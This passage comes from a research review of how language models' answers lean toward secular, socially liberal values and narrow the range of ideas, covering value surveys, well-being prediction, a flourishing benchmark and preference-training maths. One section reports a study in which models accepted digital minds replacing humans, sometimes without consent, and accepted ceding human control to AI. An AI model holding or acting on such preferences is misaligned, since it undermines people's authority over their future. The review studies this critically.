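Paul Röttger and colleagues made the best-known case against such tests in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024). They examined the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, and found that most earlier studies had forced models to choose one of its options. Models gave substantially different answers when they weren't forced to choose. Their answers also depended on how the researchers forced a choice and phrased the statement, and changed again when the models could write at length, as they do for real users. Ariba Khan and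 colleagues reached a similar conclusion about culture in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). Small changes in presentation altered which culture a model seemed to match, and a match on some issues did not predict a match on others.

Results from Rystrøm and colleagues support the criticism. They measured self-consistency as the correlation between a model's answers to repeated questions on the same topics. Repeated samples of human respondents from the same country gave correlations between 0.66 and 0.84. The models were less consistent, especially outside English. Consistency was also a better predictor than language skills of how well a model matched a population, so an apparent gain in cultural fit may only mean that a newer model answers more consistently.

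Claude's answers were much steadier in Pourdavood's study. It gave the same answer every time on 40 of the 47 questions with more than one usable reply. Repeating a question in the same words doesn't test whether the wording matters, so Pourdavood's other checks are more useful. Claude refused 15 percent of the time when instructed to choose a view and 44 percent of the time without that instruction. On the 33 questions it answered under both conditions, its answers correlated at 0.98. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, gave almost the same answers as Sonnet.

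Pourdavood also rewrote each question as a request for advice. For example, instead of being asked to rate homosexuality, the model received a message from a parent whose son had just come out and whose own parents disapproved. Claude described several views and leaned toward one in 61 percent of 715 replies, gave plain advice in 30 percent, and left the matter to the user's own culture or values in only 3.5 percent. Adding an opening sentence that named the writer's country, such as Egypt or Japan, left the position behind the advice unchanged in three quarters of the comparisons. One weakness is that a separate copy of the same Claude model judged these positions, although a human who checked 40 of them agreed closely. Another is that each request had only one wording.

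The direction of the lean holds up best against the criticism. Studies with different questions, languages and scoring methods keep placing most models closer to Western Europe and the English-speaking countries on sex, family and gender, which wouldn't happen if the models answered at random. A habit of agreeing with the question can't explain this either, because Claude accepts homosexuality but rejects the statement that men make better political leaders.

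Exact positions are much less reliable. A lead of 0.01 over Denmark means nothing if a change of wording could erase it, and claims that two particular models are nearly identical call for the same caution. The results also don't cover values in general, because Pourdavood deliberately chose the questions that divide countries most. Claude might look quite ordinary on a subject where most countries agree, such as the importance of family.

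### Is "Western" the right word?

Pourdavood argues that Claude is more than Western, because its answers to 31 of the 47 questions lay outside the range of all 90 national averages. The paper describes these as positions "that no human population holds". This makes Claude sound stranger than it is, because one person can easily choose the end of a scale, but a national average reaches it only if everyone in the country chooses it.

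One of the 31 questions asks whether people would object to having drug addicts as neighbours. An objection counts as 1 and no objection as 2. Claude's score was 2, and the highest national average was 1.64. With only two possible answers, the average reveals how many people gave each:

1 × (1 − p) + 2 × p = 1.64, so p = 0.64

In the most tolerant country, 64 percent of people gave the same answer as Claude. On the statement that men make better political leaders, Claude answered 4 (strong disagreement) on a four-point scale. The highest national average was 3.69, which means at least 69 percent of people in that country also answered 4. Claude's answers to both questions were therefore the majority view in at least one country.

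A few of the results are harder to explain in this way. On a 10-point scale where 1 means that incomes should be more equal, Claude answered 2, and no country's average was below 4.37. It is also unusual for one respondent to take the most liberal position on nearly every subject. The larger difference from a real country is that Claude's answers show no dissent. About a third of people in that most tolerant country would object to the neighbours, while Claude did not object in any of five samples.

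"American" is a poor label for this outlook, even though Haslett and colleagues use it. They compared the models only with the United States and China, so their results show only that the models are closer to the United States of the two. When Pourdavood compared Claude with 89 countries, the United States was the 14th closest. "Western" is better but still too broad. In The Economist's test, the models were much closer to people who voted for Joe Biden in 2020 than to people who voted for Donald Trump, though both groups are Western. A model's answers may resemble the views of a secular professor in Lahore more than those of a devout farmer in Texas.

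Welzel might object to any regional label. A press release about the map on Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, a German science news service, describes the worldwide movement toward self-expression as "emancipatory moral progress". On that view, a model to the right of Denmark on the map has gone further in a direction that many societies are moving. Someone who thinks a good life consists in obedience to God would deny that this is progress, and the survey cannot settle the disagreement because it records what people value, not whether they are right to value it. Some of the disputed values also concern basic rights. Zhou and colleagues found that models with less WEIRD values produced somewhat more answers that conflicted with human rights.

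"Secular, socially liberal and educated" describes most of the models more accurately than "Western" does. Grok is an exception because it shares their liberal views on personal freedom but not their secular ones.

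## What do models say when the subject is flourishing itself?

A model's answers about divorce and bribery are only indirect evidence of what it would write if asked to describe a good life. Few researchers have studied that request directly. Some studies examine images of Iranian schoolgirls' futures and stories written for named countries, but most of the other evidence comes from scores and multiple-choice questions. The closest study to a request for ten visions of 2100 is a master's thesis about 108 short texts.

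### Guessing how satisfied people are

One way to find out what a model associates with a good life is to describe a person and ask the model how satisfied that person is. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) did this for 64,000 World Values Survey participants, 1,000 from each of 64 countries. Each model received facts about a person, including age, education, income, health, country and how much freedom the person felt they had, and predicted the person's life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. The four models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, all now old.

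The researchers scored the predictions by their average distance from the truth:

Mean absolute error = average of |predicted satisfaction − reported satisfaction|

The error was 1.57 for GPT and Llama and 1.80 for Gemma, the least accurate model. Linear regression, a standard statistical method that gives each fact a fixed weight, had an error of 1.37. Gemma's error was therefore about 0.4 points larger, which Pataranutaporn and colleagues note is about as much as a person's satisfaction changes after a major event such as marriage or losing a job. The comparison favoured the regression, though, because the researchers fitted it to 80 percent of the respondents and tested it on the rest. The language models received no such training, so the pattern of their errors is more informative than the size.

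The researchers found that pattern by fitting one regression to people's real answers and another to each model's predictions, then comparing the weights. Three of the four models gave education a large positive weight in predicting satisfaction, but in the real data it made little difference among people with similar incomes, jobs and marital status. The models also gave too much weight to whether a person thought democracy was important, and they overestimated the harm from unemployment and poor health. They gave too little weight to income and to people's sense of freedom.

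The result on freedom is surprising because most models' own answers to the World Values Survey strongly favour personal freedom. But favouring freedom doesn't mean a model can accurately estimate how much feeling in control of one's life contributes to satisfaction. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspect that the models overestimate the importance of whatever people often write about as a mark of success, such as education. If so, a model's vision of 2100 might include excellent universities and fair elections but little about whether people feel in control of their own lives.

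The models also missed most of the differences between countries. Among people with similar incomes, health, education and employment, satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the US level to 1.0 point above it, depending on the country. Mexicans, Colombians and Peruvians were more satisfied than their circumstances would suggest, while Ethiopians, Iraqis and Zimbabweans had the lowest adjusted scores. The models mostly predicted differences between −0.5 and +0.5, and Llama's were within about 0.2 of zero. The models therefore predicted that a Mexican and an American in similar circumstances would be about equally satisfied, even though their input included each person's country. Part of the real variation may come from how people in different countries use rating scales, but that probably can't explain a range of three points.

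The models made larger errors in countries with lower incomes and less internet access. Pataranutaporn and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of training text from those places, which is plausible but hard to prove from a correlation. The models made their largest errors on people who rated their lives at 4 or below, so if such people are more common in poor countries, the errors would be larger there even with plenty of training text. This alternative less easily explains the results on income. Satisfaction rises more steeply with income in less developed countries, presumably because extra money matters more to people who have little, but all four models predicted nearly the same slope everywhere.

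### Unicorns, dinosaurs and a partial correction

Pataranutaporn and colleagues also tested how models generalize from text they are given to new cases. They had an OpenAI model write fake research papers about invented influences on well-being. Some of these papers linked listening to unicorn voices with higher life satisfaction and having a dinosaur companion with lower satisfaction. The researchers then wrote five more statements with meanings between those two, such as hearing messages from mythical beings and keeping an ancient dragon as a pet. They gave each model the papers and had it predict the life satisfaction of people described by one of the seven statements.

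The papers contained nothing about the five statements in the middle, but the predictions of GPT, Gemma and Llama still changed gradually from the unicorn end to the dinosaur end. When the researchers swapped the fake findings, the slope reversed, and fake papers on unrelated subjects produced no slope. Claude's predictions moved in the same direction, but too little to be statistically significant.

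Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that the models rely on similar wording instead of understanding the concepts. This conclusion is a little harsh, since a person who believed the papers might also expect a dragon to be about as bad for people as a dinosaur. The experiment shows that models readily extend a finding to things that sound similar. This tendency could be why the models overrate education, but the researchers did not test that directly.

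In a further test, the researchers tried to correct one of the largest errors by telling Claude that average life satisfaction is typically lower in sub-Saharan Africa than in most other regions. Claude had previously predicted that people in Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe would be about as satisfied as similar Americans, or more so. The added sentence brought these predictions below those for Americans, but they were still too high. It also changed the predictions for Latin American countries, which it did not mention.

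All of this concerns satisfaction, which is only one conception of the good. Correctly predicting the successful surgeon's satisfaction score of ten out of ten does not explain why a Confucian or a Muslim might think her life was going badly.

### A benchmark for flourishing

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader definition. Its Flourishing AI Benchmark comes mainly from Gloo, a technology company that serves churches and other religious organizations. The benchmark scores models on character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. The first six match the Global Flourishing Study's index, which leaves out spirituality. Hilliard and colleagues added faith, citing research in which people with ties to an active church tended to flourish.

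More than three quarters of the benchmark's 1,229 questions have a single correct answer. The others ask for advice, such as how to tell whether you are isolating yourself too much. Language models acting as experts grade this advice, along with any answers on other subjects that they rate as relevant. For instance, advice about retirement savings can earn marks for relationships if it recommends talking to one's family.

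Each dimension therefore has three scores, and the benchmark combines them with a geometric mean, which penalizes a low score more than an ordinary average does. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 answered 76 percent of the factual questions on religion correctly, the best result of any model. It scored 38 for its advice on faith and 22 for the religious side of its other answers:

Faith score = ∛(76 × 38 × 22) ≈ 40

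The ordinary average would have been 45. A second geometric mean, across the seven dimensions, gives the model's overall score.

Hilliard and colleagues tested 28 models released between 2022 and 2025. OpenAI's o3 scored highest overall, with 72 out of 100. No model reached the target of 90, which the researchers admit is somewhat arbitrary. The models averaged 81 for finances and 35 for faith.

The low scores for faith fit the secular lean in models' survey answers, and DeepSeek-R1's results suggest that a model can contain a good deal of knowledge about religion without using it in advice. However, the faith score partly measures how strongly a model's answers push the user, because the grading form also rewards answers that strongly encourage the user to act in line with the dimension. A model that explains several religious views of suffering and leaves the decision to the user may lose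 marks, although many people, including many believers, would prefer that answer to one that preaches.

The character score has a more obvious cultural problem. More than a fifth of the benchmark's questions come from a set that asks whether two actions are clearly wrong by "ordinary moral standards in the US as of 2020". In one example, the narrator talks to their mother on the phone for an entire work shift. A model that applied another country's standards could lose marks for bad character. Some scores on this set are also hard to interpret as measures of morality. GPT-4o mini got 6 percent on these four-option questions, where guessing would give 25 percent, which suggests trouble with the question format. GPT-4o mini was also one of the judges that graded the other models' advice.

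Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge that relying on models trained mainly on English text may skew their benchmark toward Western psychological frameworks and values. Models helped write many of the questions and graded the open answers, and a grader with the same cultural skew as the model it grades may score skewed advice as good. The grading form gives one point for sensitivity to different cultures and up to 12 for agreeing with the dimension's principles. The benchmark also grades each answer separately, so a model that gave every user the same conception of the good could score as well as one that offered many.

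### What happens to religion by 2050?

These scores don't show what a model would include in a description of the future. For the master's thesis *ChatGPT, describe the future in 2050* (University of Turku, Finland), Lantta (2025) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek to describe a possible, a probable or a preferable future in 2050. Lantta collected the answers on a single day in January 2025. The prompts contained no other details, because models' answers depend heavily on context.

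Lantta first planned to start a new conversation for every description, but the results were too similar. To give the models a fair chance of producing variety, he continued each conversation and asked for another future three times. The 108 texts therefore come from 27 conversations. This method probably makes the models look more varied than they would to 108 people who each asked once.

Lantta then looked for six themes related to religion or to secular ideas that people treat as sacred. A text could contain several. The table gives the percentage of texts in which he found each one.

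| Theme | All futures | Probable futures | Preferable futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital humanism (technology that serves people) | 81 | 86 | 83 |
| Secular humanism (human-centred ethics without religion) | 64 | 50 | 83 |
| Transhumanism (such as much longer lives or enhanced bodies) | 62 | 67 | 50 |
| Holistic spirituality (such as meditation or yoga) | 44 | 31 | 64 |
| Ecospirituality (such as harmony with nature) | 35 | 14 | 61 |
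| Traditional culture and religion | 35 | 33 | 47 |

The last row overstates how common religion was, because the texts contained so little about actual religions that Lantta also counted general references to tradition and heritage. The word "religion" appeared in only three of the 108 texts, and Christianity did not appear at all. Mentions of old traditions were usually brief and approving, and often combined "ancient wisdom" with modern science. The texts hardly ever described a religious community doing anything. This omission is strange even in the probable futures, since most forecasts expect large parts of humanity to remain religious in 2050.

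The preferable futures, which are the most relevant to conceptions of the good, were more spiritual than the probable ones. But their spirituality was undemanding and mostly about mindfulness, well-being and a connection with nature. A Muslim who thinks a good life consists in submission to God would find almost nothing of that life in these texts. A more specific prompt may not be enough to change this. Lantta describes a 2023 experiment in which Sarah Cooney mentioned Pope Francis and a papal encyclical in a request to ChatGPT and received an answer with nothing about religion or spirituality.

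The models also differed from one another. Traditional culture or religion appeared in 22 of ChatGPT's 36 texts, 15 of DeepSeek's and only one of Gemini's. Gemini's answers were shorter, which left less room for any theme, but 21 of them still included transhumanism.

Lantta regards the results as evidence of a secular Western bias. But he also cites research in which young Americans and Finns left religion out of their own ideas of the future, which makes the comparison with people less clear. People in Nigeria or Indonesia might well include it, but he had no comparable descriptions from them. The study is also small, and its categories depend on one researcher's choice of keywords. The strongest finding is the near-absence of the word "religion", which does not depend on those categories.

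### Are models more hopeful than people?

Most of the futures in Lantta's collection were very hopeful, while the young people in the earlier research were mostly pessimistic about the world. Bojić, Seychell and Čabarkapa (2025), in *Towards New Benchmark for AI Alignment & Sentiment Analysis*, found a similar gap on the narrower subject of AGI. They gave seven models and 337 people a 39-item questionnaire on topics such as excitement, trust, jobs and happiness. On a scale from 1 (negative) to 5 (positive), the models averaged 3.77 and the people 2.97. GPT-4 was the most positive model, at 4.12. Even the least positive model, Google's Bard, at 3.32, scored higher than the most favourable group of people, who came from an international community of futurists.

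The people surveyed were mostly Serbian, and many were between 18 and 24, so they don't represent humanity as a whole. The researchers tested the models around New Year 2024, and newer ones may answer differently. Bojić and colleagues suggest that the optimism could come from cheerful writing about technology in the training data, from post-training, or from companies wanting their products to have a good reputation. Their results cannot separate these explanations. *Your AI assistant is much more optimistic about the future of AI* (Dolan, 2026), a news report on the study, relays the concern that such optimism could gradually affect public opinion. That is possible, but the questionnaire did not measure whether talking to a model changed anyone's mind.

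The tone of the request may also affect what models write. A conference poster by Tai, Chen and colleagues (2025), *Large Language Models Reinforce Positivity Bias Toward Personal Future in Humans*, describes a small study in which people's common questions about their own futures tended to be positive, and three models matched the emotional tone of the questions. A request for "flourishing" societies is already cheerful, so a model's response may leave out views that a good life requires sacrifice or that people should accept suffering, simply because they sound gloomy.

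### Choices about the long-term future

Optimism about AI would matter more if models also agreed about what the future should be like. In a post on the online forum LessWrong in November 2026, Gundlach (2026), *What Futures Do AI Models Want?*, reports a test of models' preferences on questions such as whether to pause AI development, how much human control to give up, and whether digital minds should replace biological humans. (A digital mind is one that runs on a computer.)

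Models from different companies gave surprisingly similar answers. They were fairly accepting of futures in which digital minds replace humans, in some cases even without the humans' agreement. They also generally accepted that people might hand decisions over to AI systems if this improved lives enough, though they rejected bargains with AI systems that had escaped human control. Most preferred a world with several centres of power to one that a single AI dominates. They differed in how large an improvement in welfare they required. They disagreed more sharply about how to enforce a pause and about human authority, where Anthropic's models stood out.

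Replacing humanity with happier digital minds makes most sense if what matters is the total amount of well-being, not who has it. A Confucian would ask what had become of parents and children. Defenders of *buen vivir* would say that pleasure elsewhere could not make up for the loss of human communities and their ties to the land. Some of the agreement may come from the questions, since asking whether to give up human control for a gain in welfare assumes that one can be traded for the other.

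Gundlach calls the work exploratory. It took about two weeks, the test was designed to cost less than $20 to run, and language models wrote all the code. One of those models, Astra, also helped word the questions, and Gundlach has not yet tested how robust the answers are. Wording affected models a lot in earlier political tests, so the similarity between companies' models is not yet established and should be tested in a larger study.

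Such preferences can carry over into the advice models give. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models for the UK AI Security Institute. The models' preferences were highly consistent across two ways of measuring them. All five gave advice on charitable donations that matched their preferences without being told to, even though some simulated users had other priorities. The researchers found no sign that preferences affected performance on complex practical tasks. Describing good futures is more like giving advice than completing a practical task, so a model that prefers certain futures may well favour them when it writes a slate.

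## How narrow is the range of answers to open questions?

Researchers have found that different companies' models also write similar metaphors, advertising copy and climate policy, where they could have written almost anything. This makes it less likely that the agreement Gundlach found between models came from the subject or the wording of the questions.

### The "Artificial Hivemind"

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, such as "Name one meaning of life". They picked 100 for testing and asked three people about each. For 89 of them, at least two of the three people agreed that several different answers would be about equally good. More than 70 models then each answered all 100 requests 50 times, at a temperature of 1.

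To compare two answers, the researchers turned each into an embedding and calculated the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, *a* and *b*:

Similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

Identical texts have a similarity score of 1, and answers to two unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same request 50 times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases.

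Switching to another company's model didn't add much variety. For pairs of different models, the average similarity between answers was between 0.71 and 0.82. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81. Both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching" when asked to describe a line of slim iPhone cases.

Rewording the request made little difference either. In a smaller test with 30 of the requests and 42 models, the average similarity was 0.82 between answers to the same wording and 0.78 between answers to different wordings. The models' answers were only slightly more varied when at least one person thought a request had more than 20 reasonable answers (a similarity of 0.80, compared with 0.84 for the other requests).

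### Similar compared with what?

Two answers to the same request are bound to have a lot in common, so a score of 0.8 is less remarkable than it looks next to 0.1. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues looked for pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 percent scored above 0.8. Much of the similarity that Jiang and colleagues measured may therefore come from answering the same question. There is still some narrowing, since ordinary pairs of answers in the original data passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

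Schaeffer and colleagues also ran a version of the test on 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are newer than the models in the original study, though no longer the latest. Answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, so newer models still seem to give a narrow range of answers.

The researchers then used a Claude model to sort the answers by content. When asked for a metaphor about time, the 15 models mentioned a river in 80.5 percent of their answers. The rest used many less common metaphors, including a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier. Jiang and colleagues had described two main groups, rivers and weavers, but in the part of their data that Schaeffer and colleagues checked, 90 percent of answers mentioned a river and only 3 percent mentioned weaving. Time was also an unusually repetitive topic. Across twelve topics, the most common idea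 accounted for about 48 percent of the answers that Claude could classify.

People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, so perhaps they would give the same answer as the models. Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some in a small pilot, but didn't use them because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

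Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, found a human comparison in an older collection of chats, for which volunteers had written replies to the same prompts. They gave 390 of these prompts, in 13 languages, to 23 open models, meaning models that anyone can download. The average similarities were:

| Answers compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| One model, asked repeatedly | 0.857 |
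| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

The last two rows give the fairest comparison, because one person asked the same question 50 times might also repeat themselves. Two models gave more similar answers than two people did in 12 of the 13 languages. The exception was Basque, in which many models write poorly. The gap in similarity between repeated answers from one model and answers from different people was also larger in languages that the model translated into well. If that pattern holds, improving a model's command of a language won't by itself make its answers more varied.

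The human sample has only about three answers per prompt, and ten of the 13 languages are European. The models also wrote about four times as much as the people. Davey and colleagues cut all answers to 500 characters to check whether length explained the result for a single model, and the gap hardly changed. They did not repeat this check for the comparison between different models.

Two people's answers were even slightly less alike than the model answers that expressed different ideas in Schaeffer and colleagues' test. The prompts were different, so the comparison is loose, but models may share a style that makes their different ideas sound alike. You can't tell from a similarity score whether a slate has lost a style or a conception of the good, so someone has to look at the content.

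### Which ideas fade?

Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, tracked the ideas in models' answers. They wrote 64 versions of a question about climate change, such as "In a sentence, describe the most promising concrete pathway to resolve the climate crisis." They asked 29 models each version 50 times, which produced 92,800 answers. For eight families of models, they compared a base model with its post-trained version and with a larger post-trained model. The base models received the question as the start of a text to continue.

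A language model extracted key terms from the answers. The researchers grouped a sample of the terms into 48 topics by hand, and software sorted the rest. They then estimated how post-training changed the odds that an answer would mention each topic, allowing for differences between model families and question wordings.

Renewable energy appeared in far more answers after post-training, while alternative economic systems and socio-political approaches, such as collective action, appeared in fewer. An answer from one base model in Google's Gemma 2 family called for "a social and environmental transformation at a societal level" and described climate change as partly a problem of justice. The post-trained version's answer recommended renewable energy and carbon capture.

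For renewable energy, the difference between the base models and the large post-trained ones was a log-odds ratio of 3.8. Peter and colleagues describe this as making a mention about 44.7 times more likely, but that figure applies to the odds. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p* / (1 − *p*). Suppose a base model mentions renewable energy in 10 percent of its answers:

Odds before = 0.10 / 0.90 ≈ 0.11

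Odds after = 0.11 × 44.7 ≈ 5.0

Probability after = 5.0 / (1 + 5.0) ≈ 83 percent

The topic would then be about eight times as likely to come up. If the base model had mentioned it 30 percent of the time, the new figure would be 95 percent, about three times as high. Both changes are large, but neither is close to 45-fold. The comparison also mixes the effects of post-training and size, because the second group of models was much larger.

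The researchers repeated the comparison with questions about poverty and homelessness, using only the base models and the large post-trained ones. The odds of mentioning a universal basic income rose about 27-fold and the odds of mentioning retraining rose 11-fold, while the odds of mentioning reform of landlords' powers fell by a factor of about 22. The proposals that became more common give people money or skills, while landlord reform changes who has power over people's homes. This doesn't look like a simple shift to the political left or right, since a universal basic income would be a radical change in most countries.

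The word "concrete" appeared in every question, which is a flaw in the climate test because some answers were about the building material. When asked for the best concrete solution to survive climate change, a post-trained OLMo 3 model recommended a reinforced concrete structure. The wording may have exaggerated how much the models favor engineering, although it is less likely to have caused this problem in the questions about poverty.

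A narrower range can also be an improvement. Base models produce more irrelevant text, and renewable energy may come up so often because it is a good answer. Peter and colleagues accept that some ideas are worth losing, but they object to losing the social and political ones because climate policy researchers consider these necessary alongside technology.

The newest models in the study, which included Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano, mostly followed the same pattern. These were small, cheap versions, because sampling the best models so many times would have cost too much. Their answers mentioned carbon pricing and nuclear power much more often than those of earlier post-trained models, so the favoured ideas can change from one generation to the next. But their answers omitted alternative economic systems and socio-political approaches even more consistently.

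### Two attempts to bring the ideas back

Peter and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they asked the four newest general-purpose models for 15 ideas, told them to make the ideas bolder and more different, and only then asked the original question. The final answers were more varied and mentioned renewable energy less automatically, but alternative economic systems and socio-political approaches still hardly ever appeared, and clean transport became less common.

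The second remedy was to use ClimateGPT, a smaller model trained specifically for questions about climate change. Its answers were the most varied of any post-trained model's, and its mix of topics was closest to that of the base models, though it also differed from them on alternative economic systems. Peter and colleagues take this as support for having many specialized models instead of a few general ones. The evidence is weak, because ClimateGPT is only one model and differs from the others in more than its specialization. The equivalent for flourishing is also unclear. A model trained on Buddhist texts might describe Buddhist lives well, but someone would still have to decide which traditions get a model.

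### What will a model argue for when asked?

Someone may still be able to get an idea that a model rarely mentions by asking for it, but a slate can't include a view that the model refuses to express. A society's Overton window is the range of positions it considers acceptable to voice. In *POW*, Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025) measured a similar range for 27 language models.

The study used the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, which places people on one axis from economic left to right and another from authoritarian to libertarian. Models wrote a short essay on each statement instead of ticking a box, then repeated the task while playing eight extreme characters, such as a left-wing authoritarian. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated how far each of the more than 17,000 essays agreed with its statement. On a sample of 248 essays, its ratings matched human judgments of agreement or disagreement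 about 90 percent of the time. A model's window was the range of positions it reached across its different roles.

The windows ranged from 0.3 percent of the map for Claude 2.1 to 67.5 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Only eight models covered more than half of it, according to the published table (the text gives seven). Most models would argue for strongly left-wing and libertarian positions, but few wrote convincing essays that were authoritarian, whether left or right, or that combined free markets with social liberalism. The last gap is surprising because that combination is a respectable position in many democracies. Some models may have played the character badly, and the method can't distinguish this from a refusal.

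The windows have generally grown. Meta's Llama models went from 1.7 percent in the second generation to 50.6 percent in the fourth, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini reached 62.5 percent. When not given a character to play, the later models also tended to be further to the left and more libertarian. Users can therefore often get a newer model to argue for a missing view if they know which one to ask for, but someone who just asks for ten visions may never learn that it was missing.

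The remaining gaps could matter for visions of the good life. A society in which clergy or officials enforce a shared morality would probably count as authoritarian on this map. Some people sincerely regard such a society as good, and a model that won't write the essay probably won't describe that society sympathetically either. But Azzopardi and Moshfeghi tested political statements, and a model might describe a strict religious community warmly while refusing to defend a state that imposes the same rules.

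### From metaphors and policies to good lives

The repetition very likely extends to visions of flourishing, since it appears across many kinds of request, in several languages and in models from 2026. Lantta also found it in descriptions of 2050. Asking again, rewording the request or switching to another model will therefore probably add less variety than a user would expect. None of these studies compared AI-generated visions of a good society with ones written by people, so it is unknown how much less.

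Any prediction about which conceptions of the good would fade is much more speculative. By analogy with climate policy, models might favour visions in which better technology improves life within familiar institutions, and neglect those that require a different economy or distribution of power. *Buen vivir* would then be at greater risk than a vision of longer, healthier lives. The analogy is imperfect because climate policy has measurable aims, and some solutions meet them better than others. No comparable measure can show that a life of achievement is better than a life of devotion, so a narrow range of answers about flourishing would be harder to defend as a gain in accuracy.

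The format of the request also affects how much answers vary. The similarity studies collected separate answers instead of several in one reply, and Peter and colleagues asked for one sentence on the "best" or "most promising" solution, which makes a model more likely to give its most common answer.

The closest thing to a slate in this research is one model's list of 15 ideas from the brainstorming test. The list, written after the model was told to be bolder, included a transnational electricity grid, neighbourhood heat pumps, a ban on diesel fleets and new kinds of cement. No two items were the same, but nearly all were about technology, infrastructure or regulation, and none proposed a different economic system.

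## Why does the range of answers narrow?

A model may leave out an idea because the idea was rare in the text it learned from, or because later training made the model less likely to mention it. Comparing base models with post-trained ones helps separate these causes. In Peter and colleagues' climate test, base models mentioned alternative economic systems more often than post-trained models did, so at least part of that loss occurred during post-training, though cultural skew can begin earlier.

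### What the model has read

The training text for GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, was about 93 percent English, with 181 billion English words and only 190 million Chinese ones. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) examined a 2021 version of the model that had received very little post-training. The researchers gave it short passages with clear moral positions, mostly from outside the United States, and asked it to summarize them. A faithful summary would keep the passage's position.

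The model changed the values in 1 of 6 summaries of a passage from an Australian law that makes owning a gun a privilege, conditional on public safety. That summary warned of "the end of the right to self-defense" and urged Australians to contact their representatives. The model also changed the values in 6 of 9 summaries of a passage in which Simone de Beauvoir mocks men who dream of taming a spirited woman. One of the summaries turned this into advice about why women find "nice guys" boring. The values changed in 10 of 20 summaries of a speech in which Angela Merkel defended admitting refugees, and in 11 of 12 summaries of a French government text on secularism.

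Johnson and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the problem, so the counts don't measure how common it was. The label "American" is doubtful in places. Some summaries described Islam as a threat to France or called for limits on immigration to Germany, but plenty of French and German politicians hold those views. The model even distorted a speech by Malcolm X, who was American. It may have fallen back on the arguments that most often accompany a topic in its training text, which are frequently but not always American. Summaries of United Nations and UNESCO documents mostly kept the original values, perhaps because many other texts repeat the same official language. Johnson and colleagues suggest instead that texts negotiated by many countries are harder to reinterpret.

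The study shows that a model can replace unfamiliar values with more common ones before anyone has rewarded it for doing so. Post-training can then change the direction of the skew. Early GPT-3 sometimes leaned toward gun rights and border control, whereas most recent assistants give socially liberal answers.

### How preference training changes the odds

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training often follows. People or other models compare pairs of answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. In the classic method, a separate program called a reward model learns to predict these preferences and gives each answer a score, called its reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims for the same result without a reward model.

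A model that only pursued reward might drift into strange text that happened to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying from the old model. Let p(y) be the old probability of an answer y, q(y) its new probability and r(y) its reward. Training then looks for the q that maximizes:

Average of r(y) − β × average of log(q(y) / p(y))

Both averages are over answers from the new model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the best q, the quantity r(y) − β log(q(y) / p(y)) is the same for every answer. If it were higher for one answer than for another, shifting a little probability toward that answer would improve the total. Rearranging gives:

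q(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still need rescaling to add up to one.

Under this formula, two answers with equal rewards keep their old proportions, but a small difference in reward can shift them greatly. Suppose two conceptions of the good start at 50 percent each, β is 0.05, and the first earns 0.1 more reward. Its share relative to the second grows by a factor of exp(0.1 / 0.05) ≈ 7.4, so they end up at 88 and 12 percent. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes narrowing to the pursuit of the highest average reward, which the penalty can only hold back.

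### A taste for the familiar

The range can also narrow among equally good answers if raters prefer familiar ones. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have met before and to trust statements that are easy to process. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters carry this tendency into their judgments of text, and they call it typicality bias. (The paper also proposes a way of prompting around the problem.) They measure an answer's familiarity by the probability a base model gives it, and split the reward into two parts:

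r(y) = u(y) + α log p(y)

Here u(y) is how useful the answer really is, and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the earlier formula turns the second part into another power of p(y), because exp((α / β) × log p(y)) = p(y)^(α/β). The result is:

q(y) ∝ p(y)^γ × exp(u(y) / β), where γ = 1 + α / β

If raters prefer familiar answers at all, α is positive and γ is greater than 1. Among equally useful answers, the new probabilities are the old ones raised to the power γ and rescaled. Lowering the temperature to 1/γ would have a similar effect, except that temperature acts on each token and this formula acts on whole answers.

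Suppose a base model describes four equally good conceptions of the good life with shares of 50, 30, 15 and 5 percent, and γ is 3. The new share of the rarest is:

0.05³ / (0.50³ + 0.30³ + 0.15³ + 0.05³) = 0.000125 / 0.1555 ≈ 0.08 percent

The chance that 20 separate answers all miss it rises from (1 − 0.05)^20 ≈ 36 percent to (1 − 0.0008)^20 ≈ 98 percent. The same calculation for all four gives:

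| Conception (invented shares) | Share before | Share after | Chance that 20 answers miss it, before | Chance that 20 answers miss it, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
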